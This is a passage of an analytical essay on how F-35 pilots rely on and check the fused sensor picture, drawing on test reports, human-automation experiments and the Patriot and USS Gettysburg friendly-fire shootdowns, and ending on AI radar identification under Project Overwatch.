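The F-35s also had help from F-22s, stealthy fighters that specialise in air combat. The F-22s flew alongside them and dominated the air threats, according to Garbarino, while the F-35s attacked advanced air defences on the ground. The Aviationist's *Red Flag confirmed F-35 dominance with a 20:1 kill ratio* (2017) advises caution about the ratio because the Air Force had not disclosed the exercise rules or the F-22s' exact role. But the planners had made the exercise harder with more numerous and more skilled opponents, which would tend to lower the ratio. Nobody has published a ratio for older fighters in the same scenarios.

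The ratio could also understate the value of fusion, because when an F-35 pilot finds a target and passes it to an F-16, the F-16 is presumably credited with the kill. Watkins told Breaking Defense that the ratio "isn't that important", because the squadron was concentrating on ground-based air defences. Harris said that 49 of the 51 simulated weapons the F-35s used against missile sites succeeded, but that result also combines the effects of sensors, stealth and tactics.

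To isolate the effect of fusion, testers would need to have pilots fly the same missions in the same stealth aircraft, some using the fused picture and others using separate sensor displays. They could do this most easily in a simulator, provided it reproduced the errors of real sensors.

The aircraft at Red Flag used Block 3i software, whose fusion performance the Pentagon test office had just called unacceptable. But Watkins praised the software and said in Breaking Defense's *F-35A At Red Flag* (2017) that every mission system had worked on every flight. Both accounts could be true, because duplicate tracks, which pilots call "ghosting", can appear without any system failing. Watkins was also comparing the F-35 with F-16s that often flew with something broken. At the same hearing where Harris gave the 20:1 ratio, the F-35's programme head, General Christopher Bogdan, listed "clutter and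 ghosting" among the software problems the programme had needed to fix.

Combat has added little public evidence about how pilots use the fused picture. A successful strike doesn't show whether the pilot relied on it, because he or she may have had the target's coordinates before take-off. Squadron Leader Mike's remarks come from an RAF article about overseas operations, but he was comparing the F-35 with older fighters in general, not describing an engagement.

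### Trust and reliance

Beck told BBC Science Focus that his uncertainty about what was going on was "negligible". Venable (2016) interviewed 31 experienced F-35A pilots for *Operational Assessment of the F-35A Argues for Full Program Procurement*. Twenty-eight had noticed ghosts and other fusion glitches, but all 31 had high confidence in the improvements they had seen. Hanche (2016) wrote on the Norwegian defence ministry's F-35 blog that the radar needed to be more stable but that he was not worried. He had flown the F-16 for more than 2,200 hours and regarded working around faults as a normal part of flying fighters.

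By the time of Venable's second study, the pilots considered ghosting almost gone, and all of them expressed full confidence in the aircraft. Duplicate symbols could still appear when an F-35 turned away from a threat and no other F-35 had its radar on that threat. The radar is the most accurate sensor, and once it picks up the target again, the duplicates merge. Pilots therefore have good reason to trust the picture more ahead of the aircraft than behind it.

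These statements don't show how much pilots rely on the picture in flight. A pilot can be willing to take the F-35 to war and still doubt a particular symbol. Serving officers may also be reluctant to criticise their aircraft, and when everyone interviewed expresses full confidence, readers can't tell who checks the picture carefully. Pilots can also misjudge their own habits. In their interviews, McLaren, Williams and Beck do not mention opening the box that lists which sensors support a track. They may rarely open it, or they may open it so often that it seems too ordinary to mention. Air forces could find out how often pilots open it from the cockpit recordings used in debriefings.

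F-35 pilots seem to rely less on "check six", the habit of looking behind them for attackers that fighter pilots have learned since the First World War. None of the pilots in Venable's 2019 study said they needed a wingman close enough to see or were worried about losing the habit. Their silence is weak evidence of what they think, but F-35s do fly in wide formations, which leave each pilot dependent on the sensors and datalinks for warning of an attack from behind. Harris said that all seven F-35 losses at Red Flag happened within visual range, apparently after opponents had spotted the F-35s by eye. He did not say whether those opponents were already on the F-35 pilots' maps.

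## What do pilots do when the picture is wrong?

Public sources describe F-35 crews switching off sensors, checking information by radio, working around the map display and restarting systems in flight when the picture, or a system behind it, failed. Most of the detail comes from the Pentagon test office's reports on software from 2015 to 2017, and much of it concerns test crews, not pilots in ordinary squadrons.

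### Switching sensors off

According to DOT&E's fiscal 2016 chapter, test crews in early developmental testing turned off some sensors to prevent duplicate tracks. The office called this unacceptable for combat because the purpose of fusion is to combine data from those sensors.

Some later accounts describe the workaround as general practice. POGO's *F-35 Continues to Stumble* says that pilots have tried shutting off sensors to make the extra targets disappear, but omits that this happened early in development. DOT&E does not report squadron pilots doing it. They would also have had less reason to as the software improved. By 2018, the pilots Venable interviewed for the Heritage Foundation (2019) thought duplicates had almost disappeared.

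The workaround makes more sense in a test than in combat. A crew testing a missile launch needs one steady track and can get the target's true position from the test range. A pilot in combat doesn't have that reference and loses information by turning a sensor off. In the earlier invented example, switching off the infrared sensor would raise the standard deviation of the target's estimated position from about 48.5 metres to the radar's 200.

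The pilot could also lose track of some aircraft entirely. In Frey's hypothetical scene, only the infrared sensors picked up all 35 aircraft. Without them, the map would look tidier, but between seven and thirteen aircraft would vanish from the F-35's own picture. The exact number would depend on how many of the six aircraft on radar the electronic warfare system had also detected.

### Checking by voice

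The best-documented cases of pilots checking information by voice involve digital messages rather than tracks. F-35s with Block 3i software exchanged these messages with ground controllers over Link 16 and in Variable Message Format. Some messages arrived in the wrong format or with information missing or hidden. DOT&E found that pilots sometimes had to read the information back over the radio to confirm it, so the F-35 could not support ground troops by digital message alone, although most older aircraft in that role could.

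Pilots and controllers also had to agree on targets by voice because the F-35 could not send video to the ground. In its fiscal 2017 chapter, DOT&E says this made targets take longer to find, as did the poor quality of the targeting camera's video.

The evidence that pilots confirm tracks with each other is weaker. The National Interest's *F-35* (2018) says pilots have to work out which targets are real, "usually by verbally confirming them with other pilots", but gives no source for this. The article draws heavily on DOT&E's fiscal 2017 chapter, but that chapter's sections on mission software and weapons tests do not mention the practice, and neither do the previous year's fusion findings. Pilots of older fighters routinely compared their pictures by radio, so F-35 pilots may well do it too, but there is no good evidence that they usually do.

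A wingman's confirmation may also be weak evidence that a track is real, because F-35s share false tracks too and the wingman may be seeing the same symbol. The pilot would learn more by asking which of the wingman's own sensors has detected the object. But asking takes time, and POGO points out that some air defences can locate aircraft from their radio transmissions.

In three missile tests in the summer of 2016, control room staff on the ground had to help the pilot fire. In one, the pilot got no cue to shoot because the aircraft's software contained an outdated model of the missile, so the staff said when to fire. In the other two, the cockpit indicated a guidance failure, and the staff had to intervene before the pilot could fire. DOT&E later rated two of the three tests partially successful and one unsuccessful. The tests don't show what the pilot would have done without the control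 room.

### Working around the display

In 2016, pilots reported that weaknesses in the cockpit controls and displays, especially the tactical situation display, reduced their awareness of the battle and added to their workload. DOT&E called their workarounds "time-consuming" but did not describe them. The problem may have been wrong tracks, a display that was hard to use even when the tracks were right, or both.

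In the weapons tests, the switch that moved the cursor on the main screen had only one speed, however far the pilot pushed it, and pilots could not use it to mark moving targets by hand. Pilots also use a cursor to open the box that shows a track's confidence level and sources. If that cursor was just as clumsy, it would have discouraged them from checking them, although DOT&E does not report this.

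A pilot who doubts a ground target can look at it through the targeting camera, but many pilots considered the F-35's camera worse than those on older aircraft. To make out the target in humid air, they often had to fly closer than they wanted. This could alert the enemy or bring the F-35 within range of other threats. The pilot might then have to turn away to get enough room to attack.

Another workaround could introduce errors into the picture. Loading mission data from a portable memory device took so long that pilots often typed it in by hand in the cockpit, and they made mistakes in target coordinates, radar settings, and Link 16 and MADL assignments. A wrong MADL assignment could presumably leave a pilot without some of the wingmen's tracks, and the map might not show that anything was missing.

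### Restarting systems in flight

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Radar Problems Plaguing F-35* reports that Bogdan, then head of the programme, told a House hearing that the radar was shutting down about once every four hours. He compared the recovery to pressing Control-Alt-Delete on a Windows computer and said, "it takes a few minutes to regain picture". If two aircraft fly towards each other at 500 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by 50 nautical miles in three minutes. An opponent detected 40 miles ahead just before a shutdown could therefore arrive before the radar recovered, though other sensors or a wingman might still be tracking it.

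Pilots also had to restart other equipment during bomb tests, when the unit connecting the aircraft's electronics to its weapons failed several times. The pilot had to reset the unit and attack again, and some failures required restarting the main processor, which took minutes. The programme has since made the unit more reliable.

Pilots still sometimes have to reset mission systems in flight, which DOT&E warns in its fiscal 2025 chapter "could have severe consequences during combat". Nobody knows exactly how often, because the maintenance information system cannot log resets automatically and pilots have historically underreported them in debriefings. Published reliability figures therefore probably make the mission systems look more stable than they are. The aircraft's health monitoring does not record resets either, so DOT&E said in its February 2024 report that it could not assess how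 much software faults had reduced mission reliability.

DOT&E does not explain why pilots underreport resets. A successful reset leaves nothing for a mechanic to repair, and pilots who treat faults as a normal part of flying, as Hanche did, may not think it worth reporting.

Even innocent omissions can mislead engineers. If pilots report only one in four resets, a squadron whose records show one reset every 20 flight hours is really having one every five hours. If pilots get used to resets and report fewer each year, the software will appear to improve even if it stays the same. Engineers also lose details that could help them find the cause, such as whether a fault appears only when many aircraft are sharing data.

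DOT&E has recommended automatic recording in every annual report since fiscal 2022. Lockheed Martin told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the data in the fiscal 2024 report were "dated". Defense Daily's *F-35 Program Says It Has ‘Eliminated’ More Than 20 ‘Readiness Degraders’* quotes the programme office complaining that a DOT&E report had not adequately covered its corrective actions. Automatic logs would show whether those actions had reduced the number of resets.

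### Errors pilots can and cannot see

Nearly all these responses began when the pilot noticed something, such as a second symbol, a garbled message or a radar that had stopped working, but many errors in the fused picture produce no such sign.

| Error | What the pilot sees | Response in the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate track | Two symbols, often moving together | Test crews switched off sensors |
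| Failed system | Missing data or a fault indication | Pilots reset the system |
| False track | One normal symbol | Voice checks, according to The National Interest |
| Two aircraft merged into one track | One normal symbol | None described |
| Missing track | Empty map | None described; pilots could not recall timed-out tracks |
| Wrong identity | One normal symbol, perhaps with high confidence | None described |

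Pilots may catch some of the errors for which the table shows no response. But if a pilot misses an error, nobody will report it unless someone later compares the display with what was there. Pilots' accounts therefore overrepresent the errors they caught. Suppose a flight produces ten errors, of which six are duplicates and four are wrong identities or merged tracks. A pilot who catches only the duplicates will remember catching six errors out of six, although he in fact caught six of the ten.

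In DOT&E's tests of satellite-guided bombs, pilots flying aircraft with Block 2B software could not see which coordinates the aircraft had passed to the bomb. According to DOT&E, this contributed to pilots dropping two weapons on the wrong targets. The coordinates were not fused tracks, but the pilots had the same difficulty, because nothing in the cockpit would have shown them the mistake. Block 3F displayed the coordinates sent to the bomb but not those the bomb had loaded, so pilots still would not have seen an error in the transfer.

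In the same series of tests, pilots had a better chance when the fault was visible. In 7 of 17 tests, two cockpit indications of whether the bomb could reach its target disagreed at the moment of release, so the pilot could tell that one was wrong. In two later tests with Block 3F, the crews knew that the aircraft's range calculation was out of date, planned to use a rule of thumb instead, and completed the tests successfully.

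Switching off a sensor can hide an error that the pilot would otherwise notice. Two symbols for one aircraft are a nuisance, but they let the pilot see that the sensors' reports do not match. When a sensor is switched off, the second symbol disappears and the pilot loses that warning.

### Were pilots supervising the machine or just coping with it?

These responses could show that pilots supervised the machine competently. They noticed faults, worked around them and often finished the mission. DOT&E considered 37 of 46 guided-bomb tests valid for measuring accuracy, and in those the F-35 was about as accurate as older aircraft. The programme office told The Spokesman-Review that pilots "continually emphasize" that the F-35 is the fighter they want to take to war.

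But the accuracy result leaves out some of the failures most relevant here, because DOT&E excluded tests in which the weapon failed, the scenario was unrealistic or the aircraft's mission systems disrupted the attack. The pilots' confidence is also weak evidence of how well they catch errors, since they would feel just as confident when they missed one.

Pilots also sometimes improvised fixes that would fail in combat, and some failed even in tests. The targeting camera could swing erratically and lose its target when pointing straight down. DOT&E says pilots were trained to avoid this, but it happened in several tests and caused two failed attacks. Pilots also had to calculate by hand when their bombs would land. Of five attacks that required a precise time, two missed it by more than 30 seconds, which under normal rules would have meant calling off the attack.

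The evidence on these manual workarounds favours the more worrying explanation, at least with the software of the time. The workarounds depended on the pilot remembering an extra step or doing a calculation during an attack, and they failed even though no one was shooting back. There is much less evidence about how pilots handle errors in the fused air picture, where a missed error may leave no trace.

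Time pressure would also make the picture harder to check. Suppose checking one doubtful symbol takes 15 seconds. Checking ten would take two and a half minutes, and in that time two aircraft approaching head-on at 500 knots each would close almost 42 nautical miles. A pilot who checks carefully in a quiet exercise may have to skip most of the checks in a crowded fight.

Data from test ranges could tell these explanations apart. Researchers could line up the range and sensor records with the cockpit video and list every moment when the map was wrong. For each error, they could see whether the pilot opened the information box, pointed a sensor at the symbol, asked a wingman or changed the plan, and how long the response took.

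They would also have to count how often pilots doubted correct tracks, because a pilot who doubts everything will catch every error but have no time to fight. If pilots are supervising competently, they should catch both duplicates and hidden errors, and should still catch most of them as the number of aircraft grows. If they are only reacting to obvious faults, they will miss most of the hidden errors even in simple missions.

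Some of this work may already exist in classified form, since DOT&E's February 2024 report has a subsection on the cockpit interface and human factors.

In some of the ground-attack trials in the 2024 report, testers deliberately varied the error in the target's reported position from zero to more than 300 feet. When the position was wrong, pilots had to find the target with their own sensors and make an image from which the aircraft could calculate better coordinates. The test plan called this factor "target location confidence", so the pilots may have known when to be careful.

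Testers could run a similar test of the air picture in the Joint Simulation Environment, where the computer stores the true position and identity of every aircraft. They could secretly merge two aircraft into one symbol, or mark a friendly aircraft as hostile, and see whether the pilot notices before firing. They would have to plant errors rarely, because pilots who expect them will check the picture more carefully than usual.

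## What do experiments and friendly-fire inquiries show about relying on a machine-built picture?

Psychologists have deliberately put errors into simulated tasks since at least 1990, although the tasks are simpler than air combat and most participants are students. Several experiments compare wrong information, such as "this aircraft is hostile", with wrong advice, such as "fire". Because the F-35 mostly gives its pilot information, the experiments suggest how its pilots might handle a wrong symbol, and how much worse they might do if the computer also recommended a response.

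Military inquiries show what trained people did in war. In 2003 and again in 2024, an American crew mistook an American fighter for an incoming missile and shot it down. The inquiries can't isolate causes as an experiment can, because nobody can replay those events with a different display.

### Wrong information and wrong advice

In *Status or Recommendation*, Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify aircraft in a simplified air-defence task and decide whether to engage them. One group saw only the computer's identification of each aircraft, another saw only its recommendation, and a third saw both. All three displays helped when the computer was right. When it was wrong, the people who saw only the recommendation did worse than those who saw only the identification. This experiment is the closest to the F-35, because the identification display did much the same job as a red diamond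 or green circle on the jet's map.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested how 27 pilots handled in-flight icing. Ice on either the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the remedies are almost opposite. A pilot normally lowers the nose and adds power for a wing stall, but raises the nose and retracts the flaps for a tail stall. Nine pilots had no computer aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing what to do about it. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches, and the displays were wrong on some of them.

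Accurate help of either kind improved the pilots' handling of the ice. With inaccurate help, both groups did worse than the pilots who had no aid, especially when they used the command display or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Each group had only nine pilots, so one or two unusual people could have shifted its average, but the result is consistent with Crocoll and Coury's.

The status display result matters most for the F-35. Leaving every choice of action to the pilots reduced the harm from wrong information, but they still did worse than with no aid.

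Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be the better choice in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. How reliable it has to be depends on how much each display helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots with a status display respond correctly 90 per cent of the time when the aid is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. With a command display, the figures are 95 and 40 per cent. If the aid is right with probability p, the overall success rates are

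status: 0.90p + 0.60(1 − p)

command: 0.95p + 0.40(1 − p)

The two displays give equally many correct responses when p is 0.8. Above that, the command display gives more, even though it does more harm each time it is wrong. A designer might still prefer the status display if the errors from bad advice are the worst ones, such as firing at a friendly aircraft.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) set a computer aid to be right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Eighteen participants chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy unit. Sometimes the computer only listed information about the possible pairings. At other times it gave one of three forms of advice, ranging from a ranked list to a single best choice.

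Every kind of reliable help made decisions faster. At 80 per cent reliability, wrong advice reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, in all three forms. At 60 per cent, both did harm. One plausible reason is that people learn to distrust the computer's advice when it is wrong four times in ten, but start to rely on it when it is wrong only twice in ten.

An improvement in reliability can therefore make each remaining error more dangerous, because users are more likely to follow it, even if they make fewer bad decisions overall. In another invented example, a computer that is right 60 per cent of the time makes 40 wrong suggestions in 100, and its users follow a quarter of them, which gives ten bad decisions. A better computer makes only 20 wrong suggestions, but its users follow 40 per cent of them, which gives eight. F-35 pilots who often saw duplicates in 2016 were frequently reminded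 to doubt the map, and those who started later have probably had fewer reminders.

Rovira and colleagues recommended that designers who cannot guarantee that a system's advice is reliable should let users inspect the raw data. The F-35 only partly allows this, because its pilots can see which sensors support a track but not the original echoes.

Another way to help users is to tell them how often the machine is wrong. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* with 24 participants, who played soldiers and had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They used an aid that identified targets as "friend" or "unknown". An "unknown" might be an enemy, or a friend whose equipment had not replied. The "unknown" responses were reliable 67 per cent of the time in one condition and 80 per cent in another, and the experimenters told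 only half the participants these figures. The informed participants adjusted their reliance on the aid more appropriately.

If 67 per cent of "unknowns" are hostile, a soldier who shoots at all of them will be shooting at a friend one time in three. At 80 per cent, it will be one time in five. The display shows the same word in both cases. The F-35's confidence figure could give pilots the reliability information that Wang's informed participants had, but only if tracks marked 90 per cent are correct nine times in ten. Lockheed Martin has not published a comparison of the confidence figures with how often the tracks are correct.

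The kind of error may also matter. Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, gave controllers an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers with a reliable aid found conflicts sooner and more accurately than those working by hand, but their performance dropped when the aid was imperfect. It tended to drop further when the aid missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms, though the difference was only marginally significant. A missed conflict resembles a track missing from the F-35's map.

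### When the automation stops

The widest review of this research, a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work within one of the four stages from gathering information to carrying out an action, or if it also took over a later stage.

Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the reviewers ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them. They treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to +1, when they match. If people did significantly better with the most automated of three systems, and about equally well with the other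 two, tau is 0.82. Tau measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large, because a small but significant difference counts as much as a large one.

| As automation increases | Average tau, all experiments | Average tau, experiments that moved from analysis to choosing actions |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +0.51 (16 experiments) | +0.68 |
| Performance after the automation stops | −0.34 (9 experiments) | −0.90 |
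| Situation awareness | −0.29 (11 experiments) | Not reported |

More automation generally helped people while it worked and hurt them when it stopped. The harm was most consistent when the more automated system chose or proposed actions instead of only analysing information. The reviewers suggest that people who choose their own actions understand the situation better and so can take over more easily.

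The figure of −0.90 rests on limited evidence. Six experiments spanned the boundary between analysis and choosing actions, but according to the published results, only two measured performance after the automation stopped. Both came from the same Berlin group, two of whose members also worked on the meta-analysis. The finding is consistent with the experiments on wrong advice, but it needs more support than two studies from one group.

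It also concerns a different kind of failure, because the nine experiments in that row measured what happened when the automation broke down completely and people had to do the task by hand. For an F-35 pilot, that is closer to losing the radar for several minutes than to seeing a friendly aircraft marked as hostile. The experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Sarter and Schroeder, and Rovira and colleagues were among the 18 but did not contribute to the failure figure. Although each is small, they are the better guide to what happens when a symbol is wrong.

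### Do these results apply to skilled work?

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. A fourth-year student who has practised a task for an hour may rely on a computer more than an expert would, or may check it more because the task is new. The reviewers found no sign that experience changed the pattern, but only three experiments tested experts, so they could easily have missed an effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, object more broadly. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so laboratory tasks can't reliably predict performance in a control room. They prefer to draw design principles from observing skilled people at work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they looked for the trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control room simulator and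 did not find it.

That is a serious challenge, because an F-35 mission has more in common with running a reactor than with a student's computer task. Experts have routines for cross-checking, and they know what a plausible reading looks like. But a nuclear crew has several people and usually more time to think than a pilot in air combat. Realistic simulator studies also tend to have few participants, which makes a real effect easier to miss.

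One experiment divided the work roughly as the F-35 does. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), participants flew a simulated aircraft while monitoring other systems and attacking targets. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. People flew less accurately when they did everything by hand than under either level of automation. They also responded faster to the monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, which is why the paper recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot. However, these measurements of flying and monitoring do not show how often a pilot would have noticed that the computer had wrongly identified a target.

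None of the five experiments that compared kinds of wrong output or levels of reliability tested fighter pilots in a fighter. Their participants also encountered errors far more often than a pilot should. A system that gets a fifth of its decisions wrong would never reach a squadron, or would soon lose its pilots' trust. If the pattern Rovira and colleagues found extends to higher reliability, people may accept a rare error more readily than these experiments suggest. On the other hand, a pilot has a stronger reason to check before firing than a student who loses nothing by making a mistake.

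### The Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American ground-based air defence system. Its radar and computer track objects in the air, classify them as aircraft or types of missile, and can launch interceptors automatically. On 2 April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles hit a Navy F/A-18C returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Ten days earlier, a Patriot battery had shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

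A human-performance review by the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put these shootdowns at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements. Those engagements involved only two friendly aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so the percentage is a rough guide to the system's error rate. It was still high enough for the commanding general of the Army's air and missile defence centre to ask for the review, in addition to the official board of inquiry.

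Accounts partly disagree about what the machine showed in White's case. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. On that account, a real object was misidentified. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017), writes instead in *Army of None* (2018) that interference between Patriot radars produced false tracks of a ballistic missile. The crew was then ordered to make the launchers ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptors found White's aircraft in the area.

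Reporters with the troops had heard of similar problems. CBS-11 News (2004) reported evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. A news story in the AI Incident Database quotes CBS-11 reporter Robert Riggs comparing the experience to a bad science fiction film "in which the computer starts creating false targets". Riggs was with a different battery from the one that shot White down, so this shows that crews had reason to doubt the display, but it doesn't show what the crew that fired on White saw.

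In either version, agreement between the batteries was poor confirmation. If two similar radars make the same mistake about one aircraft, or interfere with each other, both screens will show a missile for a single reason. An F-35 pilot has the same problem when asking a wingman about a track that both aircraft received over MADL.

The Patriot crews had few independent ways to check the system's picture. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and, according to SpaceNews, found that the identification systems performed poorly and that crews could not combine data from the Patriot radar and other battlefield sensors. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft. An F-35 pilot who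 doubts a symbol can at least call a controller or another pilot.

Training had also made checking harder. According to the briefing, Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the investigation into White's death, adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. The official summary did not specify which ones, so it is impossible to tell whether following them would have exposed the error.

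There is no public figure for how long White's attackers had to decide. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2004) found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute to decide whether to engage, after the system had classified the aircraft as a missile homing on the battery's radar. The crew's training had covered general threats, but not those specific to Iraq or how to recognise false alarms. The ministry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

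A minute is enough to ask one question over the radio, but the crew had to think it was worth asking. The Defense Science Board said that Patriot was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles. If the computer had mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile (an invented rate), it would have shown about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong.

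The board concluded that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should play a larger part in choosing targets. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as saying that the underlying problem was "not exactly a surprise" and that it was puzzled nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot is a mixed case for comparing information with advice, because the computer misidentified the objects and also handled much of the response to them, which the F-35 leaves to the pilot.

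### The cruiser Gettysburg, 2024

In the second case, less of the decision was automated, at least according to what the Navy has made public. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air defence of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and anti-ship missiles at the group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), at 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, the cruiser fired one missile at each of two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The crew of the first ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target.

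The picture in the ship's combat information centre, where the crew tracks and fights air threats, showed the jets as "unknown" rather than friendly, and the crew came to treat them as anti-ship cruise missiles. Public accounts do not specify whether a person or the software identified the jets as missiles.

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest description of the technical faults. The ship's identification friend or foe system (IFF), which sends the coded queries that friendly aircraft answer, had been failing intermittently. It sometimes displayed old data, left out replies sent in the newest secure code, or failed to match replies with tracks from the network that pools radar data among the group's ships and aircraft. The last fault is a failure of data association, in which the aircraft may have answered correctly but the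 system did not link its reply to its track.

Other sources that could have corrected the picture were degraded at the same time. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead also had trouble with its radar. Fusion compensates for the loss of one source by using the others, so it protects less well when several are degraded together.

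The crew might have allowed for the faulty IFF if they had known about it, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and its operators did not know. They were much like the participants Wang and colleagues had not told how reliable their aid was.

A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters to know whether the IFF system is working. Suppose four out of five aircraft or missiles approaching the carrier are friendly aircraft, and that enemies never reply to an IFF query. If the system shows a reply from 95 per cent of friendly aircraft, a contact that shows none has an 83 per cent chance of being hostile. If the system shows a reply from only half of them, the chance is 33 per cent. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who wrongly believes the equipment is working will treat weak evidence of an enemy as strong.

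Investigators nevertheless concluded that people in the carrier group could have caught the mistake. The Washington Times cites "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Just as the shooting began, the group's legal officer noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile, so at least one display was correct. The crew could also have checked which jets were still in the air, but observers on the cruiser believed they had all landed. Some radio messages during the return had gone unacknowledged. The cruiser had not helped plan that day's strikes, and its captain was surprised to learn that jets from the strikes had new orders to defend the group.

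The investigation placed most of the blame on that captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes its judgement that, given all the information available, the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The article also reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for the duty to speak up when a colleague or superior is making a mistake. The Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

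Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". How long the captain had before the first launch is not public. About a minute passed between the two launches, and investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second. On the carrier, the officer supervising the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report, well after both missiles had reached or missed their targets.

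These findings come from the Navy's heavily redacted investigation of itself. The investigators knew the contacts were friendly when they judged what the crew should have noticed, so the correct clues stood out more to them than they would have to the crew that night. The Navy did not blame the shootdown on human error alone. An officer told The War Zone that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in the combat system.

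The case also weakens the distinction between information and advice. Nothing in the public findings indicates that a computer recommended firing. But once a crew under attack believes that a cruise missile is approaching the ship, it has little left to decide. Wrong information is probably less harmful than wrong advice only when the person still has to think about how to act on it. A pilot whose aircraft is icing up has to work out the right control movements, and may notice in doing so that a wrong diagnosis looks odd. A crew that sees a label meaning "missile, inbound" has much less chance to notice an error, and so does a pilot who sees "hostile" on an F-35's map if that label is the last condition for permission to fire.

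### From a crew to a single seat

The Gettysburg had a room full of people who might have objected. An F-35 pilot has wingmen and perhaps a controller, but nobody else in the cockpit to notice a wrong symbol. But a crew can lose information in ways that a lone pilot cannot, as the change of shift showed. A pilot who sees the IFF fail will still know about it twenty minutes later, unless they are too busy to remember.

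Pilots may also be freer to wait than a ship's captain. A captain who wrongly doubts a report of an incoming missile may lose the ship, but a fighter pilot can often turn away and look again with another sensor. An F-35 pilot already within an opponent's missile range loses that advantage and faces a choice more like the captain's.

In 2003, shortly after the loss of the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting the aircraft. The pilot assumed the radar was Iraqi, fired a missile at it and hit a Patriot battery. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) lists the attack with the two Patriot shootdowns. The warning correctly indicated a radar, but the pilot was wrong about whose it was. An F-35's software would also have suggested whose radar it was, which could have prevented the attack if correct or made it more likely if wrong.

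Inquiries also examine only incidents that ended badly. If a crew doubts a wrong symbol and holds fire, there is usually no wreck to investigate, so nobody knows how often crews catch such errors. The Gettysburg's crew tracked a third Super Hornet that night but did not fire at it, and the public accounts do not explain why.

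## How far does the F-35 experience carry over to AI that identifies targets or gives advice?

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that an F-35 had flown with an AI model that identifies radars from their signals, as part of Project Overwatch. The model's output appeared on the ordinary cockpit display, so pilots' experience with the fused picture is the closest available guide to how they would handle that output. Their experience may be a much poorer guide to how they would handle AI that also tells them what to do.

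### Project Overwatch

The F-35 normally identifies a radar by comparing its signal with the mission data file, which is difficult when the signal matches several entries or none. *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a case from patrols along NATO's eastern border in 2022. Colonel Craig Andrle, who then led an F-35 wing, said he knew from intelligence that a Russian-made SA-20 missile system was there, but the jet did not identify it as one. Andrle thought the system might have been operating in a mode reserved for war. The F-35 flagged the object, ground staff updated the data, and NATO aircraft could then recognise it.

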